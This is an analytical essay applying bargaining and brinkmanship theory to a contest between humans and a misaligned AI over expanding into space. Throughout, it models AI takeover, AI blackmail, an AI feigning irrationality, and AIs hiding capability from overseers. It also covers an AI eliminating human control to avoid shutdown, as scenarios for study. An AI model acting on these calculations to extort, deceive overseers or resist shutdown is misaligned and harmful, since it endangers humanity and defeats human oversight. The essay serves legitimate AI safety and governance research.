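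A resource-linear AI is not reckless in this sense. It wants galaxies, so a disaster that destroys them all is its worst outcome. An agent that is indifferent between conceding and disaster has a critical risk of 1, whatever it stands to win. The linear AI's critical risk depends on the stakes. It is 0.75 when the AI could win 80% or settle for 20%, but only 0.0125 when the AI wants 80% and the humans have already offered 79%. A convex AI would hold out longer than a linear one, but disaster is its worst outcome too.

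In the dispute over that last percentage point, the AI is the more timid side. Humans with square-root utility who would get 21% by winning and 20% by conceding have a critical risk of about 0.024, nearly twice the AI's. The AI now has four times as much as they do, so it would lose a great deal in a disaster compared with the point in dispute. This is why Zeuthen's process stops at two thirds, whereas a reckless agent would never prefer to stop.

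The two kinds of AI would also behave differently before any crisis. A linear AI that expected to hold 80% of the universe would give up as much as 0.8% of the universe to remove a one-in-a-hundred risk of losing everything. It would spend resources on communication lines, inspections and better control over its own weapons. A reckless AI would give up nothing to reduce the risk. The difference also matters for Schelling's argument, because one of Powell's two conditions for applying his model is that both sides consider some outcome worse than giving in, and a reckless AI does not meet it. Such an AI can threaten to destroy everything and mean it, so it has no need to leave anything to chance.

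A linear AI acts like a reckless one if conceding would leave it with nothing, for instance because the humans intend to shut it down and keep all of space for themselves. Conceding is then as bad as disaster, so the AI's critical risk is 1. The same applies to humans who expect the AI to exterminate them if they concede. A side that demands everything therefore removes its opponent's reason to yield, whatever the shape of the opponent's utility function. In the original dispute, each side is willing to consider backing down because the other offers it 20%.

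A linear AI might nevertheless want to seem reckless. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, notes that carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener, which makes the threat hard to believe. He lists four remedies. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. An AI whose goals nobody can inspect would find the last two fairly easy. If it succeeded, the humans would back down in disputes where its actual critical risk was lower than theirs, including the one over the last percentage point.

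### When neither side knows the other's limit

All these calculations assume that each side knows the other's utilities. That is a lot to assume about an AI with unfamiliar goals, or about humans who have never had to decide how much they want a billion galaxies. Ellsberg himself thought that successful blackmail is an art and that logic cannot supply the answer, because estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

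Without that knowledge, the prediction that nobody runs any risk no longer holds. Suppose another round of the 80–20 dispute carries a 10% chance of disaster, and each side plans to concede after the round if its opponent has not. Humans with square-root utility do better to hold out if they think there is at least an 11% chance that the AI will concede. For the AI, the threshold is only a 4% chance that the humans will concede. Both sides could easily be that hopeful. They would then run a 10% risk of destroying everything, even though the humans would have conceded at once if they had known the AI's critical risk.

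Powell models the general case as an auction in which each side's bid is the level of risk it will accept before it quits. Both sides face the rising danger until the lower bidder quits, and the higher bidder then wins unless disaster has already struck. Because the loser runs this risk too, neither side wants to enter an auction it is sure to lose, but both bid when each thinks it might win.

They bid much less than their critical risks, however. Critical risk is the most danger a side would accept if accepting it guaranteed victory, and a real crisis offers no such guarantee. A slightly higher bid makes the opponent only slightly more likely to quit first, and it adds danger. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. The figures of 0.75 for the AI and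 0.50 for the humans are upper limits, and two sides that were unsure of each other might stop well below them.

Beliefs also start to matter as much as preferences. In this model, a side bids more if it has more resolve or if its opponent thinks it is tough, and less if it thinks its opponent is tough. Humans with a lower critical risk than the AI could therefore outbid it if the AI overestimated their resolve. The chance of disaster rises as one side goes from looking weak to looking evenly matched, when the ranking is most in doubt, and falls again as that side comes to look clearly stronger.

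Powell's earlier models, in which the two sides take turns to move, give even more reason to doubt the simple rule. In Powell (1987), *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, and some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute adversary. Powell (1988), *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, says it is misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve. Greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail and lower its expected payoff. Correcting the sides' misperceptions of each other may even make a crisis less stable. So even if the AI has a higher critical risk, we cannot conclude from that alone that it will probably win.

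Greater risk aversion on one side could also hurt the other in Osborne's war of attrition, where waiting means lost production but carries no danger of disaster. The more risk-averse people on each side concede earlier. A rise in risk aversion among potential opponents leaves a person better off if both bargainers come from a single population, but worse off if they come from two separate populations, which is the closer analogy to an AI facing humans. In equilibrium, each side concedes just fast enough to make the other willing to wait. More risk-averse people need to see faster concessions before they will wait, so greater risk aversion on one side can make the other side concede faster.

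The AI will stay in for a 4% chance of success, while the humans need 11%. This is still an advantage if both sides hold similar beliefs about each other, so these results do not show that the humans would win. But under incomplete information, the AI is not guaranteed to outlast the humans, and the weaker side may not notice in time that it is weaker.

### Whether the danger can be turned up slowly

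Brinkmanship also needs a danger that the sides can raise gradually and stop. In the simplest version of Powell's model, the risk grows as the crisis goes on, and each side decides only when to quit. Powell cites Barry Nalebuff's result that the speed of this growth does not change the total risk the states run, because they quit sooner when a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly.

The size of the steps by which each side can raise the risk can matter a lot. Suppose the mildest available threat in the 80–20 dispute carries a 60% chance of disaster. The linear AI could rationally make that threat if it were sure the humans would concede if disaster did not strike, but the humans could not rationally make it at all. If the mildest threat carried an 80% chance of disaster, neither side could use it, and the AI's greater tolerance for risk would not help it. With steps of 1%, both could begin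 to escalate. Interstellar probes might make for large steps, since a fleet travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light is hard to call back, and an order to stand down could arrive years late. A side that conceded after the fleet had left would give up its share without reducing the risk much.

Each side may also have to accept more risk in order to use more force. Military power plays almost no part in the standard account of brinkmanship. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds it by letting a challenger choose how much force to use, where more force means more risk of escalation. The more likely it is that the defender has the greater resolve, the less force the challenger uses. In a dispute over space, satiable humans defending their last 1% might therefore face a smaller attack as well as a more hesitant attacker, provided that the AI understands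 how much that 1% is worth to them.

Finally, these calculations assume that disaster ruins both sides equally. A war that killed every human but left the AI a few working factories would raise the AI's utility from disaster, and therefore its critical risk. A disaster that spared the humans would raise theirs. If the AI could salvage 10% of the universe, its critical risk in the 80–20 dispute would rise from 0.75 to about 0.86. If satiable humans could salvage the same 10%, they would have almost nothing to fear from disaster, and the AI could no longer frighten them into giving up anything they needed.

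## The case that humans hold the stronger threat over expansion

The disaster in the brinkmanship example destroys everything, but a struggle over launches could end with nobody leaving the solar system and people still living on Earth. A resource-linear AI would then lose nearly everything it wanted, while people who mainly want a good life at home could accept this outcome. They could therefore credibly threaten to stop all expansion unless the AI respects their interests.

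Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the calculations here are a reconstruction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar threat in a different setting, where a misaligned superintelligence too powerful for humans to escape takes part of what they produce. The humans threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would make taking from them unprofitable, and a patient superintelligence then pays in advance for goods it would otherwise steal. That threat works only while the AI wants what people make, whereas humans can threaten its expansion as long as they are able to stop it from expanding.

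The forum post *Mutual assured destruction used against AGI* suggests that a few people stationed away from Earth could ruin an AI's plans if it wiped out everyone else. A commenter replies that anything powerful enough to threaten all humans on Earth could probably defeat this threat too. The post proposes revenge after humanity has lost its home, so the proposal does not depend on people being content with little.

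### What the disaster leaves standing

Suppose that a disaster in the 80–20 dispute leaves the square-root humans with a secure 10% and the AI with nothing. The humans' critical risk rises from 0.50 to

(√0.8 − √0.2) / (√0.8 − √0.1) ≈ 0.77.

That is just above the AI's 0.75, so the humans can now outlast it. The order reverses when the disaster leaves them about 9%.

| What survives the disaster | Humans' critical risk | AI's critical risk |
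|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5% for the humans | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10% for the humans | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10% for each side | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 10% for the AI | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The humans' lead depends on a disaster that spares them and not the AI. If both sides save 10%, the AI is ahead again.

A tenth of the reachable universe is also far more than the solar system. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how to govern space settlement, mentions billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems. On those figures, one star system is at most a millionth of a billionth of that total. If the disaster spared only the solar system, the square-root humans' critical risk would stay at 0.50. Even the satiable humans in the earlier examples would be badly off, since they need about 1% of the universe to get most of what they want.

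People lose little by denying expansion only if their utility curve flattens out at roughly the scale of one solar system. The argument depends on human values being like that, and whether they are is a separate question.

### What people want beyond their home

This example treats the humans' home as 1% of the universe to keep the arithmetic readable. It considers two kinds of people who get about 99% of all possible value from that home. The first kind values everything beyond the home linearly, and settled for exactly 1% when the fallback was a contested launch. The second kind has utility 1 − e^(−500y), where y is their share of the universe, and wants almost nothing beyond the home.

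Under a different fallback, nobody expands if talks fail. The humans keep their home and the AI gets nothing. The table shows the humans' share under Nash's solution with each fallback, and their critical risk in the 80–20 dispute.

| What humans want beyond home | Share if the fallback is a launch | Share if the fallback is no expansion | Critical risk if nothing survives | Critical risk if the home survives |
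|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every galaxy equally | 1% | 50.5% | 0.006 | 0.76 |
| Almost nothing | 1.2% | 2.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Both kinds of people would lose about 1% of all possible value if nobody expanded. Yet the first kind can now get half of the universe by negotiating, while the second kind gets about 2%.

Once the home is safe, only people's preferences about the rest of the universe affect the bargaining. The first kind of people value the rest linearly, as the AI does. The second kind would lose little from a failed negotiation and gain even less from winning one.

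The useful comparison is therefore between what a party could lose by holding out and what the same party could win. Denial would take away 1% of the humans' utility and all of the AI's, but those percentages are on different scales, so it is misleading to argue from them that the humans have the better threat. A safe home reduces what the humans could lose, which makes them much tougher bargainers if they also want a lot of galaxies. If they are satiated, they can bear denial but have little reason to hold out for more.

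Satiable people can still use the threat to defend what they have. If the AI demanded Earth, they would rather stop all expansion than give it up, and they would hold firm however likely a disaster was, as long as it would spare Earth. People would also find the threat easier to carry out if they disliked what the AI planned to build and preferred to leave the galaxies empty.

### Threats against the home

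This argument assumes that humanity's home survives, but an AI might destroy it. People depend on a biosphere, and Christiano worries that an AI that does not need one can threaten it. He also notes that AI relies on vulnerable infrastructure, so each side can threaten the other.

Even a small threat to the home can undo the humans' advantage. In the example where the disaster spares 10% for the square-root humans, a 6% chance that it also destroys this refuge puts their critical risk back below the AI's. The more people value home compared with everything else, the more such a threat weakens their position. If they get 99% of their value from home and value the rest of the universe linearly, a one in ten thousand chance of losing the home is enough to put the AI ahead, and a 1% chance cuts their critical risk from 0.76 to 0.34.

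The humans' ability to wreck the power plants and factories the AI relies on doesn't cancel this out, because the calculations already assume that the disaster leaves the AI with nothing. The humans could remove their disadvantage by protecting their home, but not by finding more ways to hurt the AI.

### What a threatened AI would do

An AI facing a threat to its expansion may try to remove the threat instead of giving in. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns to resources, gives the simple example of a risk-neutral AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. That AI will cooperate only if people offer it more than half of the universe.

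More generally, suppose the AI has a secure share s and could try to seize everything, succeeding with probability q and getting nothing if it fails. A resource-linear AI values the attempt at q and cooperation at s, so it attacks whenever q is greater than s. Humans whose utility is the square root of their resources would attack in the same position only if q were greater than √s. With a secure share of 1%, the AI would attack if its chance of success were above 1%, while the humans would need a chance above 10%.

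A threat that leaves the AI with almost nothing therefore has a serious drawback, because once the humans have stopped expansion, s is close to zero and almost any attempt to break out is worthwhile for the AI. An AI that expects the humans to stop it has the same reason to act first.

The AI is much less inclined to attack if it has a lot to lose. Under the 64–36 settlement from the contested launch, it would need a better than 64% chance of success to attack. The square-root humans would need only 60%, so they would be slightly quicker to break the deal. Satiable humans want so little of the universe that they could leave the AI 95%, and it would then attack only if it were more than 95% confident of winning.

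But Forethought points out that an AI given a very large share might soon be able to seize the rest, and that it might not trust humans to hand over so much. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will honour a 95% offer, and expects to get nothing if they don't, it will attack whenever its chance of success is above 47.5%. If humans keep the power to stop launches, the AI has even less reason to trust them, because they could use that power to break their promise later. To deter the AI, they have to convince it that they would stop its expansion if it attacked, but not otherwise.

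The AI's willingness to gamble might benefit humans in one way. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's proposal, *Risk averse AIs*, suggests that takeover attempts with very little chance of success might reduce the overall risk of takeover, partly because an attempt is clearer evidence about an AI than a deal is. People might prefer an AI that reveals itself by attacking with a 2% chance of success to one that waits. In the launch dispute, this helps only if people survive the failed attempts with their home intact.

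An AI that wants distant galaxies may also be hard to wear down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that people might shut down. An AI that gives enough weight to future rewards does better by eliminating human control, even when the risk of shutdown is small. A short-sighted AI does not, even when the risk is considerable, because it values the future too little to justify the immediate sacrifice. An AI competing for distant galaxies must be patient, because they take so long to reach.

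### Mohseni's model of leverage

The humans' threat must therefore impose a large enough loss on the AI to matter, and must do so for a long time. Aydin Mohseni (2026) gives a condition for this in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Mohseni asks whether people can remain better off than they were before AI if they must rely on bargaining with an AI that does not care about them.

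In Mohseni's model, the two sides divide one unit of resources. Humans receive a share x, which has diminishing returns for them and is worth 1 − e^(−sx), where s now stands for how productively they use resources. An independent AI values resources linearly, turning its share, 1 − x, into κ(1 − x) units of whatever it wants, where κ is its capability.

The benchmark for humans is their situation before AI, when they had all the resources but s was only 1. That situation was worth 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can reach the same level with a smaller share, which Mohseni calls x_h and which equals 1/s with these functions. If AI makes resources three times as productive, people need a third of them to be as well off as before, and if it makes resources a hundred times as productive, people need 1%.

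Humans have two kinds of leverage. One is the AI's dependence on human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If the AI would keep a fraction θ of its productivity without them, this leverage is 1 − θ. The other is γ, the cost that humans can impose on the AI if talks fail, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. As long as γ is no larger than θ, an AI with no care for humans will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

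x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose humans need a third of the resources and can impose a loss of 0.2 on the AI. If the AI would be 80% as productive without them, their leverage is 0.4, which is enough to secure that share. Their leverage falls to 0.2 if the AI becomes fully independent, so they could no longer secure it.

The fully independent case, where θ is 1, matters most for a powerful AI. The AI produces κ(1 − x) with a deal and κ(1 − γ) without one, so it prefers the deal only if x is less than γ. Since people need more than x_h to be better off than before, a deal can suit both sides only if x_h is less than γ.

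Humans may still not get that deal. Suppose they need 1%, γ is 0.2, and failed talks would cost them half of what they had before AI. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, Nash's solution gives the humans 3.3%. But as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, their share falls towards 0.4%, which is less than half of what they need and leaves them no better off than if the talks had failed.

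The humans' threat over expansion is therefore strongest when the AI would lose a lot if talks failed and the humans would lose nothing. Humans with a secure home would lose nothing because they would keep everything they had before, so they can refuse any deal that leaves them worse off. Christiano's point about fragility is a reason to doubt that they would keep it.

Mohseni also observes that if humans' leverage came only from the losses they could impose, the AI would do better without them and would always have a reason to look for a way to get rid of them.

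### Whether the cost keeps up with the AI's capability

Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AI becomes more capable. This is an assumption of the paper, not a result of the model, and it requires the losses humans can impose to grow more slowly than the AI's potential output. Suppose humans could destroy facilities worth 50 units of output to the AI. If its potential output is 100 units, γ is 0.5, but γ falls to 0.05 if potential output rises to 1,000 units and humans can still destroy only 50.

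A threat to expansion itself does not shrink in this way. Suppose that almost everything the AI wants is in space, and that humans have probability b of stopping it from expanding at all. Without a deal, the AI expects to produce (1 − b)κ, so γ is b. If its capability increases tenfold, it can do ten times as much with the galaxies, so it loses ten times as much if it never reaches them. Mohseni's reason for expecting γ to shrink therefore does not apply, unless greater capability also makes the AI harder to stop.

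The humans' leverage depends on their chance of stopping the AI, and the enormous value of the galaxies does not reduce that leverage. The two sides should therefore argue about that chance, which is probably lower if the AI is more capable.

Humans may also need only a small chance of success. If the whole reachable universe is being divided, people could be as well off as before AI with little more than their home, so x_h is tiny. An AI that values resources linearly would rather leave them the solar system than run a one in a million risk of losing everything else. This is a strong result for humans, but by a low standard. Mohseni does not claim that life before AI is the right standard, and someone who wanted a fair division of the universe would find this outcome very poor.

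It also assumes that the AI would attack only to get the humans' resources. The AI may care much more about their ability to interfere. If it thinks that leaving people alone gives them a 5% chance of eventually stopping its expansion, then removing them is worthwhile at any chance of success above 95%, however little it wants the solar system.

### How long humans could stop a launch

Nobody knows how easily one side could stop another from leaving the solar system, but the AI has an advantage because it may need to succeed only once. Suppose humans have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, the attempts are independent, and one escaped probe is enough to claim everything. The chance of stopping ten attempts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In Mohseni's model, that would still give enough leverage to people who need a third of the resources, but an eleventh attempt would lower the chance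 to 31% and leave them with too little. People who need only 1% would keep enough leverage against up to 43 attempts.

These assumptions are crude. A single escaped probe would be worth much less if the humans could send their own probes and claim most of the galaxies first. On the other hand, the attempts would probably not be independent, since an AI that found one way past human defences could use it again.

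Humans may be unable to control a probe after it has left. In its essay on space settlement, Forethought describes an aggressor that conquers an occupied galaxy, and notes that neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response. It therefore proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that can enforce a few basic rules wherever the probe settles. This might mean delaying launches until people have chosen the rules. If Forethought is right about these delays, humans can use a threat over expansion only before the probe leaves, and something aboard the probe has to enforce any terms they want the AI to observe afterwards.

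The opportunity could close even earlier. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* divides the contest into a struggle for Earth, then for the solar system, then for the galaxy, and argues that the first two are likely to decide the outcome. Industry in space could use the energy it collects to build more of itself, so a small lead might grow until a rival could not catch up. An AI that gained such a lead could protect its launches by force.

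Commenters on the post doubt parts of this. One expects every faction with the technology to start at about the same time, because none could risk waiting. Another thinks the practical difficulties of working in space make it less likely that one actor would dominate permanently. The post describes the estimated construction time as a subjective opinion. The broad idea that early advantages compound seems reasonable, but it gives little guidance on whether humans would have years or decades.

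Stopping launches is the easier way to deny the AI space, but it is also a weaker threat if the AI is patient. If people only watch for launches and stop them, they leave the AI's ambitions intact and have to keep succeeding. With a 1% chance of failure each year, they would have about a 37% chance of holding out for a century. A patient AI could regard this as a delay. To threaten it with a permanent loss, people would have to do something much more drastic, which would be more likely to endanger their own home.

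A deal based on this leverage might not last once humans lose it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people could strike a mutually beneficial deal with an AI that wants to preserve itself while it was too weak to disempower them, but that the deal would probably last only until it could take over. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes a middle range of AI power in which deals are possible. People don't need a deal with a weaker AI, and a stronger one is more likely to escape successfully than people are to keep their promise, so even if it wants very little, it would choose to escape.

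Humans might also misjudge how much time they have. In another part of Mohseni's paper, humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and capability is easy enough to hide, all of them hide it, aligned or not. Humans who planned to use their threat at the last safe moment could easily miss that moment.

Humans' bargaining power also depends on who holds the threat. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical human groups, competition leaves each group with no more than it would get without a deal. An AI that needed permission or help to launch could likewise turn to whichever group asked for the least. But if each of several groups could stop a launch alone, the AI would have to satisfy all of them. Each additional group with that power, however, might also use it by mistake.

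Humans have a reason to use their leverage early, because it may not last. In Mohseni's two-period model, people can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI after the first period, or let it continue and bargain again from a weaker position. In one example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 and failed talks become much worse for humans. If the AI doesn't care about them, people halt the transition in 65% of the later situations Mohseni considers, even though some division would have left one side better off and neither worse off. They would have let the transition continue if the AI could have bound itself to such a division in advance. Mohseni recommends building the means for such commitments while people can still say no, because the terms of any later commitment would reflect the AI's greater power.

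## The case that the difference is a reason to trade, and how trade could fail

The AI may also be able to insure humans against risk. A homeowner pays an insurer to bear the risk of a fire because the insurer, with thousands of policies, is much less affected by any one loss. In a dispute over space, both sides can gain if an AI that values resources linearly takes on the risk and the humans give it part of their expected share in return.

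### Buying out the humans' chance

A winner-takes-all contest with even odds and no danger of disaster is worth half the universe to the AI, but only a sure quarter to square-root humans. Any division that gives the humans between 25% and 50% is therefore better for both sides than the contest. If the humans get 37.5%, the AI gets 62.5% instead of an average of 50%, and the humans value their share as much as a 61% chance of everything.

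The entire gain from a deal comes from the difference between the two parties' utility curves. This contest would not destroy any resources, so avoiding it saves none. If both parties valued resources linearly, each would insist on at least half, so neither would gain from a deal.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* illustrates such gains with a graph that plots one value system's success against another's. The expected results of a winner-takes-all fight lie on the straight line between total victory for one side and total victory for the other. The possible compromises lie on a curve, and if it bulges out beyond the line, some compromise is better for both sides than fighting. The essay's example is a dispute between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, whose values conflict but are not complete opposites. In the contest over space, the humans' diminishing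 returns make the curve bulge. An equal division gives the AI 0.5, the same as the contest, but gives the humans 0.71.

The gains from trade can be very large. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, imagine that most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other accessible galaxy, and each group would get nearly the best future it could imagine. An AI that values resources linearly could take the minority's place in this bargain.

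Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some reasons for trade to matter less as technology advances. Investors with superintelligent advisers, for example, might rarely disagree about the future. Different attitudes to risk would still matter wherever a risk cannot be removed. In their example, even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

### Bets on the size of the universe

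If nobody knows how many resources are within reach, the two sides can agree to a split that depends on the amount. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* proposes that the party more willing to take risks get a larger share if the universe turns out to be big, in exchange for giving up its share if the universe turns out to be small.

Suppose the reachable universe is equally likely to hold 0.5 or 1.5 units of resources, and the two sides have agreed to split it equally. The humans, whose utility is the square root of their resources, will get 0.25 or 0.75 units, which they consider as good as a sure 0.467. If the AI guarantees them 0.48 units instead, the humans are better off. The AI then keeps 0.02 units of a small universe or 1.02 units of a large one, an average of 0.52 instead of 0.50.

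Satiable humans, with utility 1 − e^(−100y), have more to gain from this bet if the universe might be tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that only 0.01 units are reachable, and otherwise one full unit is. An equal split would leave these humans with only 0.005 units in the bad case. They would accept as little as 3.6% of the full universe in exchange for the AI's half of the tiny one. The AI would agree to the exchange for an extra 0.06% of the full universe, so a very wide range of terms would suit both.

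An AI with convex utility would be even more willing to trade. In one of the essay's stories, two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, are equally likely to be poor, with 10 gold each, or rich, with 40 gold each. Amicus has diminishing returns and Vespasian has convex utility, so they agree that Vespasian will give money to Amicus if they are poor and Amicus will give the same amount to Vespasian if they are rich. If the amount is 10 gold, Amicus ends up with 20 or 30, while Vespasian ends up with nothing or 50. If utility is the square root of gold for Amicus and the square of gold for Vespasian, the pact raises Amicus's expected utility from 4.74 to 4.97 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,250.

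### Trade between two resource-linear sides

If humans also valued resources linearly, they would have no reason to compensate the AI for bearing risk. But the relationship would not necessarily be zero-sum. Linearity means only that each side would accept a fair bet over galaxies, and the two sides could still want different galaxies or want some of the same things done with them.

For example, suppose there is one unit of resources, half of it in nearby galaxies. Humans value nearby resources at 2 per unit and distant ones at 1, while the AI values both at 1. If each side gets half of the nearby and half of the distant resources, the humans' share is worth 0.75 to them and the AI's is worth 0.50 to it. If the humans then trade all their distant galaxies for more nearby ones and end up with 40% of the total, all nearby, their share is worth 0.80 and the AI's is worth 0.60. Both sides gain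 from the trade even though both value resources linearly.

The AI and humans could also pool resources on projects that benefit both. Any agent with plans for the universe wants to understand physics and mathematics, so both sides could use the results of a very resource-intensive simulation. Both would want protection against hostile aliens, or against an experiment that might trigger vacuum decay and destroy everything. If each is better at some kind of work, they can specialise, and if they hold different beliefs, they can make bets that each expects to win.

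It is less clear how large these gains would be once technology is mature. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is especially unlikely to help much when both sides have linear values and neither discounts the future. Each side probably considers one highly specific use of matter best, and a compromise would be a poor version of both. Similar values may even leave less room for trade. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, because no single act of worship can honour both gods.

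An exception is a product that both sides value. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people can spend their resources on simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or on "consensium", which everyone values no matter who pays for it. In a stylised case, each person gets a utility of 1 by spending on their own simulations and 1,000 if everyone funds consensium. With only two parties, the gain is much smaller. If each controls half of the resources, both do better by funding the common good whenever each values a unit of it more than half as much as a unit of its own favourite product. An unaligned AI might not value any of the things that humans value at least half as much as what they want for themselves.

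Human labour is no more secure a basis for trade. In a discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper about economic exchange between humans and AI, one of its authors concedes that conditions could change until no mutually beneficial trade is possible.

The timing of a deal may matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider people who value some goods with steeply diminishing returns and everything else linearly. If these people bargained now, they might get most of what they want just by securing the first kind of good. Once they are very rich, they only want more of what they value linearly, so a small concession no longer satisfies them.

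### When a peaceful division exists

The contested launch may also destroy everything. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that when fighting harms both sides, rational opponents normally have some division that both prefer to fighting. The result assumes that they agree about the odds, can divide what they are fighting over, and are not risk-loving.

Suppose the AI would win with probability p and the humans with probability q, where p and q add up to less than 1 because there is also a chance of disaster. A party with a linear or concave utility function never values a gamble at more than its average, so the AI would settle for a share p of the universe or less, and the humans for a share q or less. The share left over is at least as large as the chance of disaster, and any risk aversion on either side makes it larger.

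Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because, as he puts it, strategic models don't apply to humans who step on anthills. In his example, each side has an even chance of winning a war that is certain to destroy a fifth of the resources. The war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each resource-linear side, the same as the contested launch. Square-root humans find the certain loss of a fifth slightly better than a 20% chance of losing everything, so the smallest share of the universe they would accept is 20% in Goldstein's war but only 16% in the contested launch.

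The table gives the smallest and largest shares the AI could receive in a settlement that both sides prefer to the launch.

| AI's utility | Humans' utility | Smallest share for the AI | Largest share for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| x | √y | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| x | 1 − e^(−100y) | 0.40 | 0.995 |
| x² | √y | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| x² | y | no settlement | no settlement |

Diminishing returns on the human side widen the range from 20 points to 44. If the sides settle at Nash's solution, most of the extra room benefits the AI.

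The last row violates Fearon's condition. An AI with convex utility x² rates the launch at 0.4, like the others, but it would need a guaranteed 63% of the universe to be as well off, because 0.63² is about 0.4. Resource-linear humans want at least 40%. Together they need at least 103%, so no division suits both.

A slight taste for risk in the AI would not prevent a deal. With utility x^1.5, the AI would accept 55%, and resource-linear humans would still be willing to give it that much. The range of splits both sides would accept closes when the exponent reaches about 1.8. With square-root humans, it stays open until the exponent reaches about 5.3, because they would concede much more to avoid the launch. Risk-averse humans can therefore keep the peace with an AI that would fight bolder humans, but they give up more galaxies to do so.

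### The last human and the convex AI

Even when no division is acceptable to both sides, they may be able to agree on a lottery. The convex AI and the resource-linear humans could toss a fair coin for the universe, which gives each side a 50% chance of everything instead of the 40% chance it has in a launch. The AI gets the gamble it wants without the risk of disaster.

A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* applies the same solution to the story of the last human, who has a bomb that could destroy the reachable universe. In the story, a convex AI attacks the human's house even though it will almost certainly fail. If the attack has a one in eight billion chance of success, the human could instead offer the AI a lottery with a one in seven billion chance of winning. If the AI wins, it gets the house. If it loses, it switches itself off and returns the world. The AI should prefer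 the lottery because the odds are better. The human would almost certainly recover everything, so the commenter wonders whether the human was the unreasonable one in the original story.

The commenter grants that the loser of the draw has no obvious reason to honor the deal. An AI that had just lost would be giving up the entire world and getting nothing in return, and it would keep its word only if it was the kind of agent whose promise-keeping the human could reliably predict. The same goes for a coin toss over the universe.

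Commenters also disagree about whether anyone would have to deal with a powerful convex AI. One expects such an AI to keep gambling until it has nothing left, and a smarter one to lose everything sooner. The reply is that chances to win a great deal by risking everything may be rare, and that a lone superintelligence with many copies of itself would find it hard to risk its life at all. A convex AI would also probably be caught before it left Earth. Cosmic expansion carries stars out of reach every day, so the AI would take extreme risks to launch a moment sooner.

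A cautious AI might not cooperate either. One commenter suspects that some AIs with diminishing returns would consider it safer to kill all humans now than to risk them building a bomb.

### Deals that begin with a threat

The humans gain by selling their chance in a contest only if they would have faced the contest anyway. Suppose the contest again has even odds and no danger of disaster, but the two sides start from a peaceful, equal division. The AI threatens to fight for everything unless it gets 70%. The square-root humans value the fight no more than a sure 25%, so they give in and accept 30%. Compared with fighting, this looks like a mutually beneficial trade, but the humans have gone from 50% of the universe to 30%.

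The AI's threat is believable because it loses nothing on average by fighting. It values a 50% chance of everything as much as the half it already has. The humans cannot make the same threat, since they would be giving up half of the universe for a gamble they value only as much as a guaranteed quarter. A 20% chance of disaster makes the AI's threat less convincing, because fighting is then worth only 40% of the universe to it, less than its current half. So the difference in risk attitude that gives the two sides a reason to trade also lets the AI extort the humans, and the extortion works best when fighting is unlikely to end in disaster.

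Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish trade from threats by asking whether the arrangement has made the world worse in one party's view. In their example, Bob cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't, can commit to mistreating many of them unless he gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he would have preferred a world without Alice. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, which summarises the essay, adds that groups could make such threats credible by modifying themselves or entering binding commitments.

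Even a few executed threats might cancel much of what trade achieves. If a terrible outcome counts for more than a good one, or takes fewer resources to produce, then spending a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. Threats that nobody executes can still transfer resources to whoever is most willing to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill's optimism about trade depends heavily on how this problem is resolved, but they say they have not looked into it closely. They also doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

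### Disagreement about the odds

Fearon's argument assumes that both sides agree on who would probably win. If an AI and humans both value resources linearly, and each side believes it has a 60% chance of winning the launch, each will hold out for 60% of the resources and they will fight.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between humans and AI. There are no past wars of this kind to consult. Capability tests measure the share of questions a system answers correctly, and nobody knows how to convert that into a chance of military victory. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on an AI. AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and people understand little about how the systems form plans.

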